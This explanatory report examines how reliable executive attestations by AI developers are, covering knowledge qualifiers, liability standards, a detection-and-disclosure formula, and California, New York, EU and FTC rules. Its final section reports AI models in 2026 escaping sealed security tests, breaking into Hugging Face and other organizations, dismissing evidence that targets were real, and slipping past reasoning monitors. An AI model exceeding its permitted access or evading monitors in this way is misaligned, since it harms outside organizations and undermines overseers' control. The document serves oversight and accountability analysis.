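# How reliable are executive attestations about what AI developers have deployed?

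## What is an executive attestation, and how can it be honest but wrong?

An executive attestation is a statement of fact that a company officer makes, in their own name, to someone who will rely on it. The chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies have signed attestations about their companies' accounts since 2002. Executives of companies that develop large AI models now tell regulators, courts, investors and the public which models are in use, who uses them and which safety practices the company follows. An attestation is a certification if a law, court order or contract requires it and sets a penalty for a false one.

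Outsiders depend on these statements because they can check so little themselves. They can open a public chatbot, but they can't watch a model that only the company's engineers use, or see what a particular customer did with a model last month. An executive may lie about such things, but an honest executive can also sign a false statement, because in a large company the facts may never have reached them.

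### One sentence and its parts

Suppose that at the end of March the chief executive of an AI developer sends a state agency this statement: "To my knowledge, no model we deployed caused a critical safety incident this quarter." The chief executive is the signer and the agency is the recipient. The fact being attested is the absence of such incidents. The period is January to March, so an incident in the last week of December falls outside it. "To my knowledge" is a knowledge qualifier, which limits the statement to what the signer knows. The penalty is set out in the law or contract that required the statement, not in the statement itself. Without a penalty, the agency has little more than the executive's reputation to rely on.

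Whether an attestation is true depends heavily on how its terms are defined. Under California's SB 53 (2025), in the AGORA archive's copy, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. An executive who uses the word that way can truthfully sign the sentence after a quarter in which a model caused an incident inside the company, even though the law's duty to report incidents also covers internal models. "Critical safety incident" is also narrower than it sounds. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and a thief needs to run the model) counts only if it results in death or injury.

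The qualifier affects the meaning of the attestation more than any other part. Lawyers who negotiate company sales have thought hardest about it, since a seller has to make dozens of factual statements about the business. Winston & Strawn's *Defining "Knowledge" in a Purchase Agreement* (2018) compares a flat statement that nobody is threatening to sue the company with the same statement "to Seller's Knowledge". The added words shift the risk of an unknown lawsuit from the seller to the buyer. In the AI example, they shift the risk of an unknown incident to the agency and the public. Read strictly, the sentence describes what the executive knows, so it stays true however many incidents took place, provided the executive heard of none.

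How bad this is depends on whose knowledge counts and on what counts as knowing. One clause in Law Insider's database of agreements, *Knowledge of the Acquirors*, limits the seller's knowledge to the "current actual knowledge" of three named people and disclaims any duty to investigate. The alternative is constructive knowledge, which is what a person would have learned by asking with reasonable care. Buyers of companies now usually get constructive knowledge into the contract. Winston & Strawn report that it appeared in 61% of deals in the mid-2000s and in 82% by 2016–2017, and Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026) puts it at 90% in a sample of 139 agreements. Winston & Strawn attribute much of the trend to insurance, which left sellers with less to lose from a false statement, so the trend doesn't show that sellers came to accept the argument for constructive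 knowledge. Buyers will also often settle for actual knowledge if the named people include the heads of the relevant departments, which suggests that choosing the right people can partly replace a duty to ask around.

### What the signer has to know

Attestations by AI developers concern three kinds of fact, and an honest signer can go wrong on each of them for different reasons.

A public deployment leaves evidence that outsiders can find, but internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, may not. Internal deployment can begin when a single team starts running an unreleased model on its own work.

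The company knows which customer pays the bill, but it may not know that the customer resells access or that the customer's staff use the model for something not mentioned in the contract.

Safety practices are harder to describe accurately, because a statement such as "we test every model before release" summarizes many people's decisions and is false if even one test was skipped.

To be confident of the invented sentence, the chief executive needs a correct list of deployed models, some information about what customers did with them, and monitoring that works, even though the sentence appears to be only about incidents.

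### Five states of mind

Whether the law punishes a false statement usually depends on the signer's state of mind. The possible requirements can be ranked by how much the accuser must prove.

The lowest threshold is liability without fault, for which a false statement is enough. The usual example is Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before offering securities to the public. The law firm Simpson Thacher describes the liability of the issuer (the company itself) as "virtually absolute", even for an innocent misstatement.

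The next level up is negligence, where the signer did not know the statement was false but should have. The same Section 11 holds individual directors and signing officers to this standard. They are not liable if they investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it. The statute, *15 USC 77k* in the U.S. Code, makes its defences available to everyone except the issuer. The company can therefore be liable for a false statement even when the executive who signed it is not liable because they investigated properly.

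Recklessness requires more than negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that many US states have drawn on, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who signs despite knowing that the incident log has been broken since January is reckless, while one who never thought about the log is at most negligent.

Willful blindness means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acting to avoid confirming it. Actual knowledge is the highest level. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because courts cannot directly observe what a person knows. Winston & Strawn note that judges allow an inference of actual knowledge where the circumstances show that a person "must have known".

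Under the *Model Penal Code*, ignorance is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so the same uninformed executive may be guilty under one rule and blameless under another. The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly make false claims for US government money. Its definition of "knowingly" in the U.S. Code (2010) covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and requires no proof of intent to defraud. The Department of Justice (2023) gave the same definition in a brief to the Supreme Court. A signer who was merely careless is therefore not liable under the Act. SB 53 requires less fault, close to negligence, since it exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

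### Four ways for the sentence to fail

Go back to the chief executive in March, and suppose that there was an incident in February.

In the simplest case the executive read the incident report and signed anyway. That is a lie.

In another, a security manager asks for ten minutes to talk about something worrying in a customer's account, and the executive deliberately avoids hearing about it by putting off the meeting until April. Companies have a motive for such avoidance whenever a written finding could later be used as evidence against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, argues that firms bury the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper there is no reason to expect AI to be immune.

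Or an engineer may have seen the February incident, filed it as an ordinary bug and closed the ticket, so the information never reached the chief executive. Winston & Strawn point out that courts can attribute to an employer what an employee learned on the job, which means the company may be in a worse legal position than its chief executive.

Finally, an attestation can be honest but wrong because nobody in the company noticed an incident. This could plausibly happen with one of the events on California's list, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, because the deception itself makes the incident hard to detect.

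The table sets these cases against the ladder, for a signer whose statement turned out to be false.

| | No fault | Negligence | Recklessness | Willful blindness | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Deliberate avoidance | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Safe, unless a court infers knowledge |
| Fact never passed upward | Liable | Liable if a reasonable signer would have asked | Liable only if the signer saw that reports were not getting through | Safe | Safe |
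| Fact nobody found | Liable | Liable if a reasonable search would have found it | Liable only if the signer saw that the search was inadequate | Safe | Safe |

The table also assumes that the rule requires a statement of fact without a qualifier such as "to my knowledge." If the executive added that qualifier and the rule requires only that the statement match what the executive actually knew, the last two rows contain no false statement to punish.

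In April, all four cases look to the agency like a quarter in which nothing happened. Accounting researchers have studied a version of this problem for decades. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) models managers who have no information, managers who withhold it and managers who disclose it. In that model, investors can sometimes detect the withholding afterwards, but only if they learn the bad news from another source. The managers then give themselves away by promptly producing figures showing that things are not quite so bad.

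### What a clean certificate is worth

How much a recipient should learn from a clean certificate, meaning one that reports no incident, depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability of an incident before anyone signs. Let d be the detection rate, the share of incidents that the company's own systems find and that reach the signer. Let c be the disclosure rate, the share of those incidents that the signer reports. Lying lowers c, while deliberately avoiding knowledge of incidents, failing to notice them and failing to pass reports up to the signer all lower d.

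Take 1,000 company-quarters with p at 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. There are 200 with an incident and 800 without. If d is 30% and every signer is perfectly honest, companies find and report 60 of the 200 incidents. The other 140 companies sign clean certificates in good faith, alongside the 800 that had nothing to report. So 140 of the 940 clean certificates are wrong, or 14.9%. In general, the chance of an incident given a clean certificate is

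p(1 − dc) / [p(1 − dc) + (1 − p)]

The certificate lowers the recipient's probability estimate only from 20% to 14.9%, even though the signature is genuine. If d were 95%, the estimate would fall to 1.2%.

Dishonesty adds little to the risk when detection is poor. If signers conceal one in ten known incidents (c = 90%), the risk rises only from 14.9% to 15.4% when d is 30%, but it nearly triples, from 1.2% to 3.5%, when d is 95%. The formula uses only the product of the two rates, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. A penalty for lying therefore reduces the risk most at a company that already detects most of its incidents.

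The formula assumes that a company with no incident always signs. A nervous executive who has found nothing might still refuse, but would be as likely to refuse with an undiscovered incident as with none, so these refusals don't change the result if no one lies. Using a single detection rate for all incidents is a more serious simplification, since an incident that injures people in public is far easier to find than one inside a company's own systems.

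Both rates have been measured in hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department independently identified harm to patients, then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), surveys returned by 154 hospitals about 266 harm events showed that 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many cases staff did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. The companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that 15 of the captured events had to be reported under federal or state rules, and that hospitals had reported 5 of them. Fifteen events is a tiny sample, and hospitals differ from AI companies.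 Still, with p at 20%, a detection rate of a half and a disclosure rate of a third, the formula gives a 17.2% chance that an incident occurred despite a clean certificate.

So far d has been fixed for each company, but companies choose how hard to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn about the dangers of their products. In their model, firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news. A duty to disclose removes that option, which gives firms less reason to investigate. A rule that raises c can therefore lower d. If it raised c from 90% to 100% but led companies to cut detection from 30% to 20%, the risk behind a clean certificate would rise from 15.4% to 16.7%.

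The result depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper reports that it also holds where firms pay for harm only if they were negligent. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm its product causes even if it was not at fault, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Their model concerns liability for the harm itself, not for a false statement about it, so it applies to certification only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because an executive who is liable only for what they know has a reason not to find out.

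## What must AI developers state about their models, and who has to sign?

Laws in California and New York require AI developers to describe their models and report serious incidents, but neither law requires an executive to sign anything. The company makes the statement and pays any penalty if it is false. A 2024 California bill that came close to becoming law would have made a senior officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. AI executives do put their names to some documents, including share-offering filings and a White House accord, but no law yet makes them certify which models are in use or what those models did.

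### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risk from internal deployment. The company decides what to write on each topic, but failing to follow its own framework is a violation. This gives lawyers a reason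 to keep the wording vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

The law also requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so a model used only within the company doesn't need a report.

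Large developers must separately and confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The duty covers only assessments that exist, so a company that does little assessment can report very little. The company's framework limits this somewhat, because it must describe how the company assesses internal risk, and the company must follow it.

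Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts for an incident that nobody finds. Developers also don't have to state that they had no incidents. If the office receives no reports in a quarter, it must infer that there were no incidents, even though nobody has vouched for that.

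The public does not see the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, both of which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could plausibly cover a chief executive's remarks in an interview if the executive was speaking for the company.

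SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it does not specify whose good faith counts. An engineer may know that a test was skipped while the person drafting the system card believes it took place. Contracts for the sale of a company name the people whose knowledge counts, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. For the smallest company that counts as large, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

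SB 53 mentions officers and directors only in its whistleblower provisions, which require a large developer to share employees' anonymous safety reports with them at least quarterly. A developer could still bind itself to obtain an officer's signature by including that step in the internal governance practices its framework must describe.

### What New York changed in March 2026

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

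The amendment removed "knowingly" from the ban on false statements, which matters for signers who are unaware of a problem, but several law-firm notes still describe the old rule. A note in the National Law Review, for example, describes a ban on "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits that word and bans materially false or misleading statements on the same subjects as California's law, with the same exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also summarizes the ban without "knowingly". Under the earlier wording, a company that had not found out about a problem had a complete defense, but now its ignorance must also be reasonable.

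The summaries and the text also differ on penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. The text sets that cap for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties apply to large developers, and the Attorney General brings the case.

New York's incident deadline is shorter and starts differently. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion once it has the evidence, though it can still avoid collecting the evidence. New York also gives the regulator more control over the summaries of risk from internal use, because a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the new AI office in the state's Department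 of Financial Services agrees.

Unlike California, New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the same office. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The contacts answer questions from the government but don't certify anything.

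If the disclosure statement contains false information, the office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct it. This provision has no exemption for good faith, so New York's strictest liability applies to some of the least important facts, such as a company's address.

That could change without a new law. The office sets the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". It can also adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If these powers are read broadly, the office could ask for a list of deployed models and an officer's signature, and a developer would need to supply both to operate in the state. A developer would probably reply that a form designed to record owners and contacts can't be used to require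 this much. The department already requires senior officers at banks and insurers to sign annual statements about cybersecurity.

The two laws cover safety practices in some detail but deployment only in part. They require little information about customers. A transparency report gives a model's intended uses, but no required document shows how the model is actually used. Neither law requires a developer to list its internal models or say who has access to them.

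### The signature California almost required

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to submit an annual certification of compliance to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury.

That clause drew heavy criticism. The startup accelerator Y Combinator warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a good-faith mistake would not be a crime. His reading was closer to the usual meaning of perjury, but section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. An officer who honestly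 believed the certification would still have had a strong defence, but one who signed without any basis for belief would have been taking a risk.

In August 2024 the Assembly amended the bill to drop the proposed agency and replace the certification with a "statement of compliance" sent to the Attorney General. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury, leaving civil penalties. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign the statement.

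The version the legislature passed also required a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement and any third parties the officer relied on. This requirement may have been more useful than the perjury clause. The threat of prosecution for lying raises the disclosure rate, while having to describe the checks gives the officer a reason to do some, which can raise the detection rate. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or invent a review.

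Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message criticized it for regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they operated in high-risk settings. He did not cite the requirement for an officer's signature. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, which did not include that requirement.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. A provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, supply information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

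The Act places more duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 specifies how to meet these duties. Signatories agreed to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, and to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

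The Act doesn't name an officer who must sign, but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, this power began in August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine that large gives the company a good reason to check its answers, but any pressure on a particular executive has to come from inside the company.

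### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

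The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. US-listed companies have a similar structure for their accounts, but their chief executives also certify the result, which the accord does not require. The six signed a promise about future conduct, so it isn't an attestation in the sense of a statement of fact.

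The pact is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If the companies hire auditors, their executives will at least have better information on which to base later statements.

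Ten days later the administration took a harder line. Anthropic had told the government about incidents it discovered in late September, in which a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group responsible for AI, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the whole statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident. The statement also doesn't define an incident or specify who has to report it, so a company could find it hard to know whether it had complied.

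### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older rule, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer, so the 29 September accord can't have prompted it.

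The FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and seeks marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies. With both kinds of record, investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew at the time.

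Ignorance is an unusually weak defense under Section 5. The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone, and a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises "we test every model before release" therefore needs the evidence before it publishes the claim. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) argues that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" could become testable claims when they appear in a sales presentation. He also points to the agency's statement on unfairness, which covers sellers who withhold critical information (a low disclosure rate, in the terms used earlier) and those who fail to generate it (a low detection rate).

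The FTC can act on a claim only if it matters to consumers, which leaves out most of what a developer might tell a state agency in confidence. A first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, and fines follow if the company breaks that order. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC has not announced a case against either company.

The demands do produce a kind of certification in the meantime. Under the FTC Act, a company that hands over documents must include a certificate that it has produced everything demanded, sworn by a named person who knows the facts about the production. The certificate doesn't cover whether a model is safe. Curi's source also said that the FTC plans to compel top executives to testify about their products. An executive under oath can answer "I don't know", but investigators can then ask why not.

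### What executives sign for investors

The Securities Act requires a company's chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors to sign its registration statement. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026. Once a registration statement takes effect, signers can be liable under Section 11 for material misstatements in it, and their best protection is a reasonable investigation.

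This rule gives a named executive a clearer reason to find out than any other that applies to AI developers today. But a safety failure belongs in the filing only if a reasonable investor would care about it. An internal model's misbehavior might never meet that test if it doesn't affect the business.

### Who can sue

Most of these rules leave enforcement to a government body. A watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 could press the Attorney General to act but could not itself sue for the penalty. New York's law states that it creates no private right of action.

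California's unfair competition law may offer a way around this. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can base a claim on the breach of another law. Public prosecutors can sue under it, and so can any private person or group that has lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to countering the practice can count as such a loss.

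Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, used that law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. They want a judge to halt development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence, and that no defendant had responded by 13 November.

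The suit is mainly about what the companies build, so it may not settle much about false statements. The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public warnings being true. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a passage from Anthropic's registration statement about harm too large for the insurance industry to cover. A cautious lawyer could conclude that candour about risk is dangerous, even though SB 53 was meant to encourage it.

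The text of SB 53 doesn't settle whether a private group could use the unfair competition law against a false statement that the Act forbids. Only the Attorney General may recover the penalty, which suggests that the legislature wanted a single enforcer. But the Act also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, and an injunction isn't a penalty. Until a court decides, developers can't be sure that only the Attorney General can sue them over such a statement.

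The table sets out the main statements, including the two versions of SB 1047, which never became law.

| Statement | Recipient | Signer | Mental state | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and transparency reports | Public | None named | False statements exempt if in good faith and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | California Attorney General |
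| SB 53 internal-use summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | None named | Same exemption for false statements; incident deadline runs from discovery | Same | California Attorney General |
| RAISE Act framework, reports and summaries | Public and the Department of Financial Services | None named | Same exemption for false statements; incident deadline runs from determination or reasonable belief | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, large developers only | New York Attorney General |
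| RAISE Act disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | None named | None specified | $1,000 a day | The department's AI office |
| SB 1047 certification, as introduced | Frontier Model Division | Chief technology officer or more senior | Willful falsehood | Criminal, for perjury | Prosecutors |
| SB 1047 statement of compliance, as passed | Attorney General | Chief technology officer or more senior | No perjury clause | Civil | California Attorney General |
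| EU documentation and incident reports | AI Office, some to the public | None named | Intention or negligence | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| White House accord | President and public | Six executives | None | None | None |
| Safety claims to consumers | Consumers | None named | None for deception; reasonable basis required | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it | FTC |
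| Certificate with documents for the FTC | FTC | A person with knowledge of the production | Knowing falsehood | Criminal, for a false oath | Department of Justice |
| Registration statement for a share offering | Investors | Chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer, majority of directors | None for the company; negligence for signers | Damages | Investors |

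## Can the person who signs know what has been deployed and what it did?

A company can make an accurate statement about its models only if someone there knows the facts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its models were responsible for one break-in, and Anthropic learned of its earliest incident about seven months after it happened. Both companies had records of what the models had done, but nobody at Anthropic had looked at the relevant ones. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs, but the people in charge did not grasp their importance.

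Developers know much less about what their customers do with a model. Sometimes they have agreed not to keep records of this use, or they have no technical way to see it.

### When OpenAI found out

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking skill, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August.

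| Date | Event | Who at OpenAI knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models reach the internet from work meant to be sealed off | An internal team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | Security staff respond, but their leaders don't see the wider problem; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
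| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert | Security staff investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible |

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were probably behind the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same sequence, reporting that OpenAI made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation. A Reuters report carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face's announcement.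 Their account fits OpenAI's dates, though Reuters could not establish why staff had started looking through the logs.

But a team inside OpenAI had known since late May that models were getting onto the internet when they shouldn't. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this and the June alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had already established that the activity was real.

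### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, four of them against the same organization. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew this was false.

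By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that waited for victims to complain would not have heard about these incidents.

Anthropic found them in a day, but its first search missed a set of runs. It came across these in August while collecting transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to security. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that a first automated pass had flagged 9.2 million of the roughly 481 million transcripts and that Claude had reviewed those. It said the search had found the same four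 incidents and nothing else as serious.

That result is reassuring, but it does not rule out milder cases. It also depends on automated reviewers, which can be misled. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, which had seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims, because closer study showed that the models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real. An officer who had certified the July account would have been off by one on the number of incidents and wrong about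 much of the explanation.

### A certificate on 1 July

If a regulator had asked both chief executives on 1 July to sign the following statement, it would have been false at both companies: "Between January and June, none of our models reached the internet from a test or training run that we meant to seal off."

If the attestation had begun "to my knowledge," both chief executives could probably have signed it truthfully, since nothing the companies have published suggests that either knew. A rule that also counted what they would have learned by asking staff would have treated the two cases differently. At OpenAI, the teams running the models would probably have mentioned the May observations if asked, and the June alert was only four days old. At Anthropic, no employee knew, so someone would have had to search the records.

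The invented sentence is stricter than California's law, which counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Neither company has reported any such death or injury, so the signers might have been able to certify that there were no critical safety incidents even if they had known everything that happened.

They could also have certified what the company had checked, which is a narrower and more useful claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. An officer could have signed a statement saying this on 1 July, and it would have shown the regulator where the gap was.

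To justify the unqualified sentence, a search would have had to cover every sealed test and training run since January. That includes those of early model versions, such as the one in the January incident, and tests built by outside partners, where all four of Anthropic's incidents took place. The search would also have needed network records, because a model's own account of what it is doing can be misleading. The developer may not have all the evidence. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

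The signer would also need a complete list of models. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the break-in. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. An executive who certified the shutdown on 23 July would have been wrong for six days. The company was looking for only one family of models, and doing so in an emergency, whereas a routine certificate would have to cover all of its models.

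### How many runs someone has to read

No group of people can read all of this. Seetharaman reported for Reuters in August that OpenAI often ran several tests at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. A common solution is to check a random sample, but that works badly when what reviewers are looking for is rare.

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a reviewer picks 1,000 runs at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one affected run is

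1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

A reviewer would have to read a sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three incidents. The chance of catching all three in that sample is only about 13%, because two of them consisted of a single run each. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 137,000 runs, which is nearly all of them.

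Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 1,000 random runs, the signer can be 95% confident only that no more than about 420 of the 141,006 runs are affected. All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every affected run they examine.

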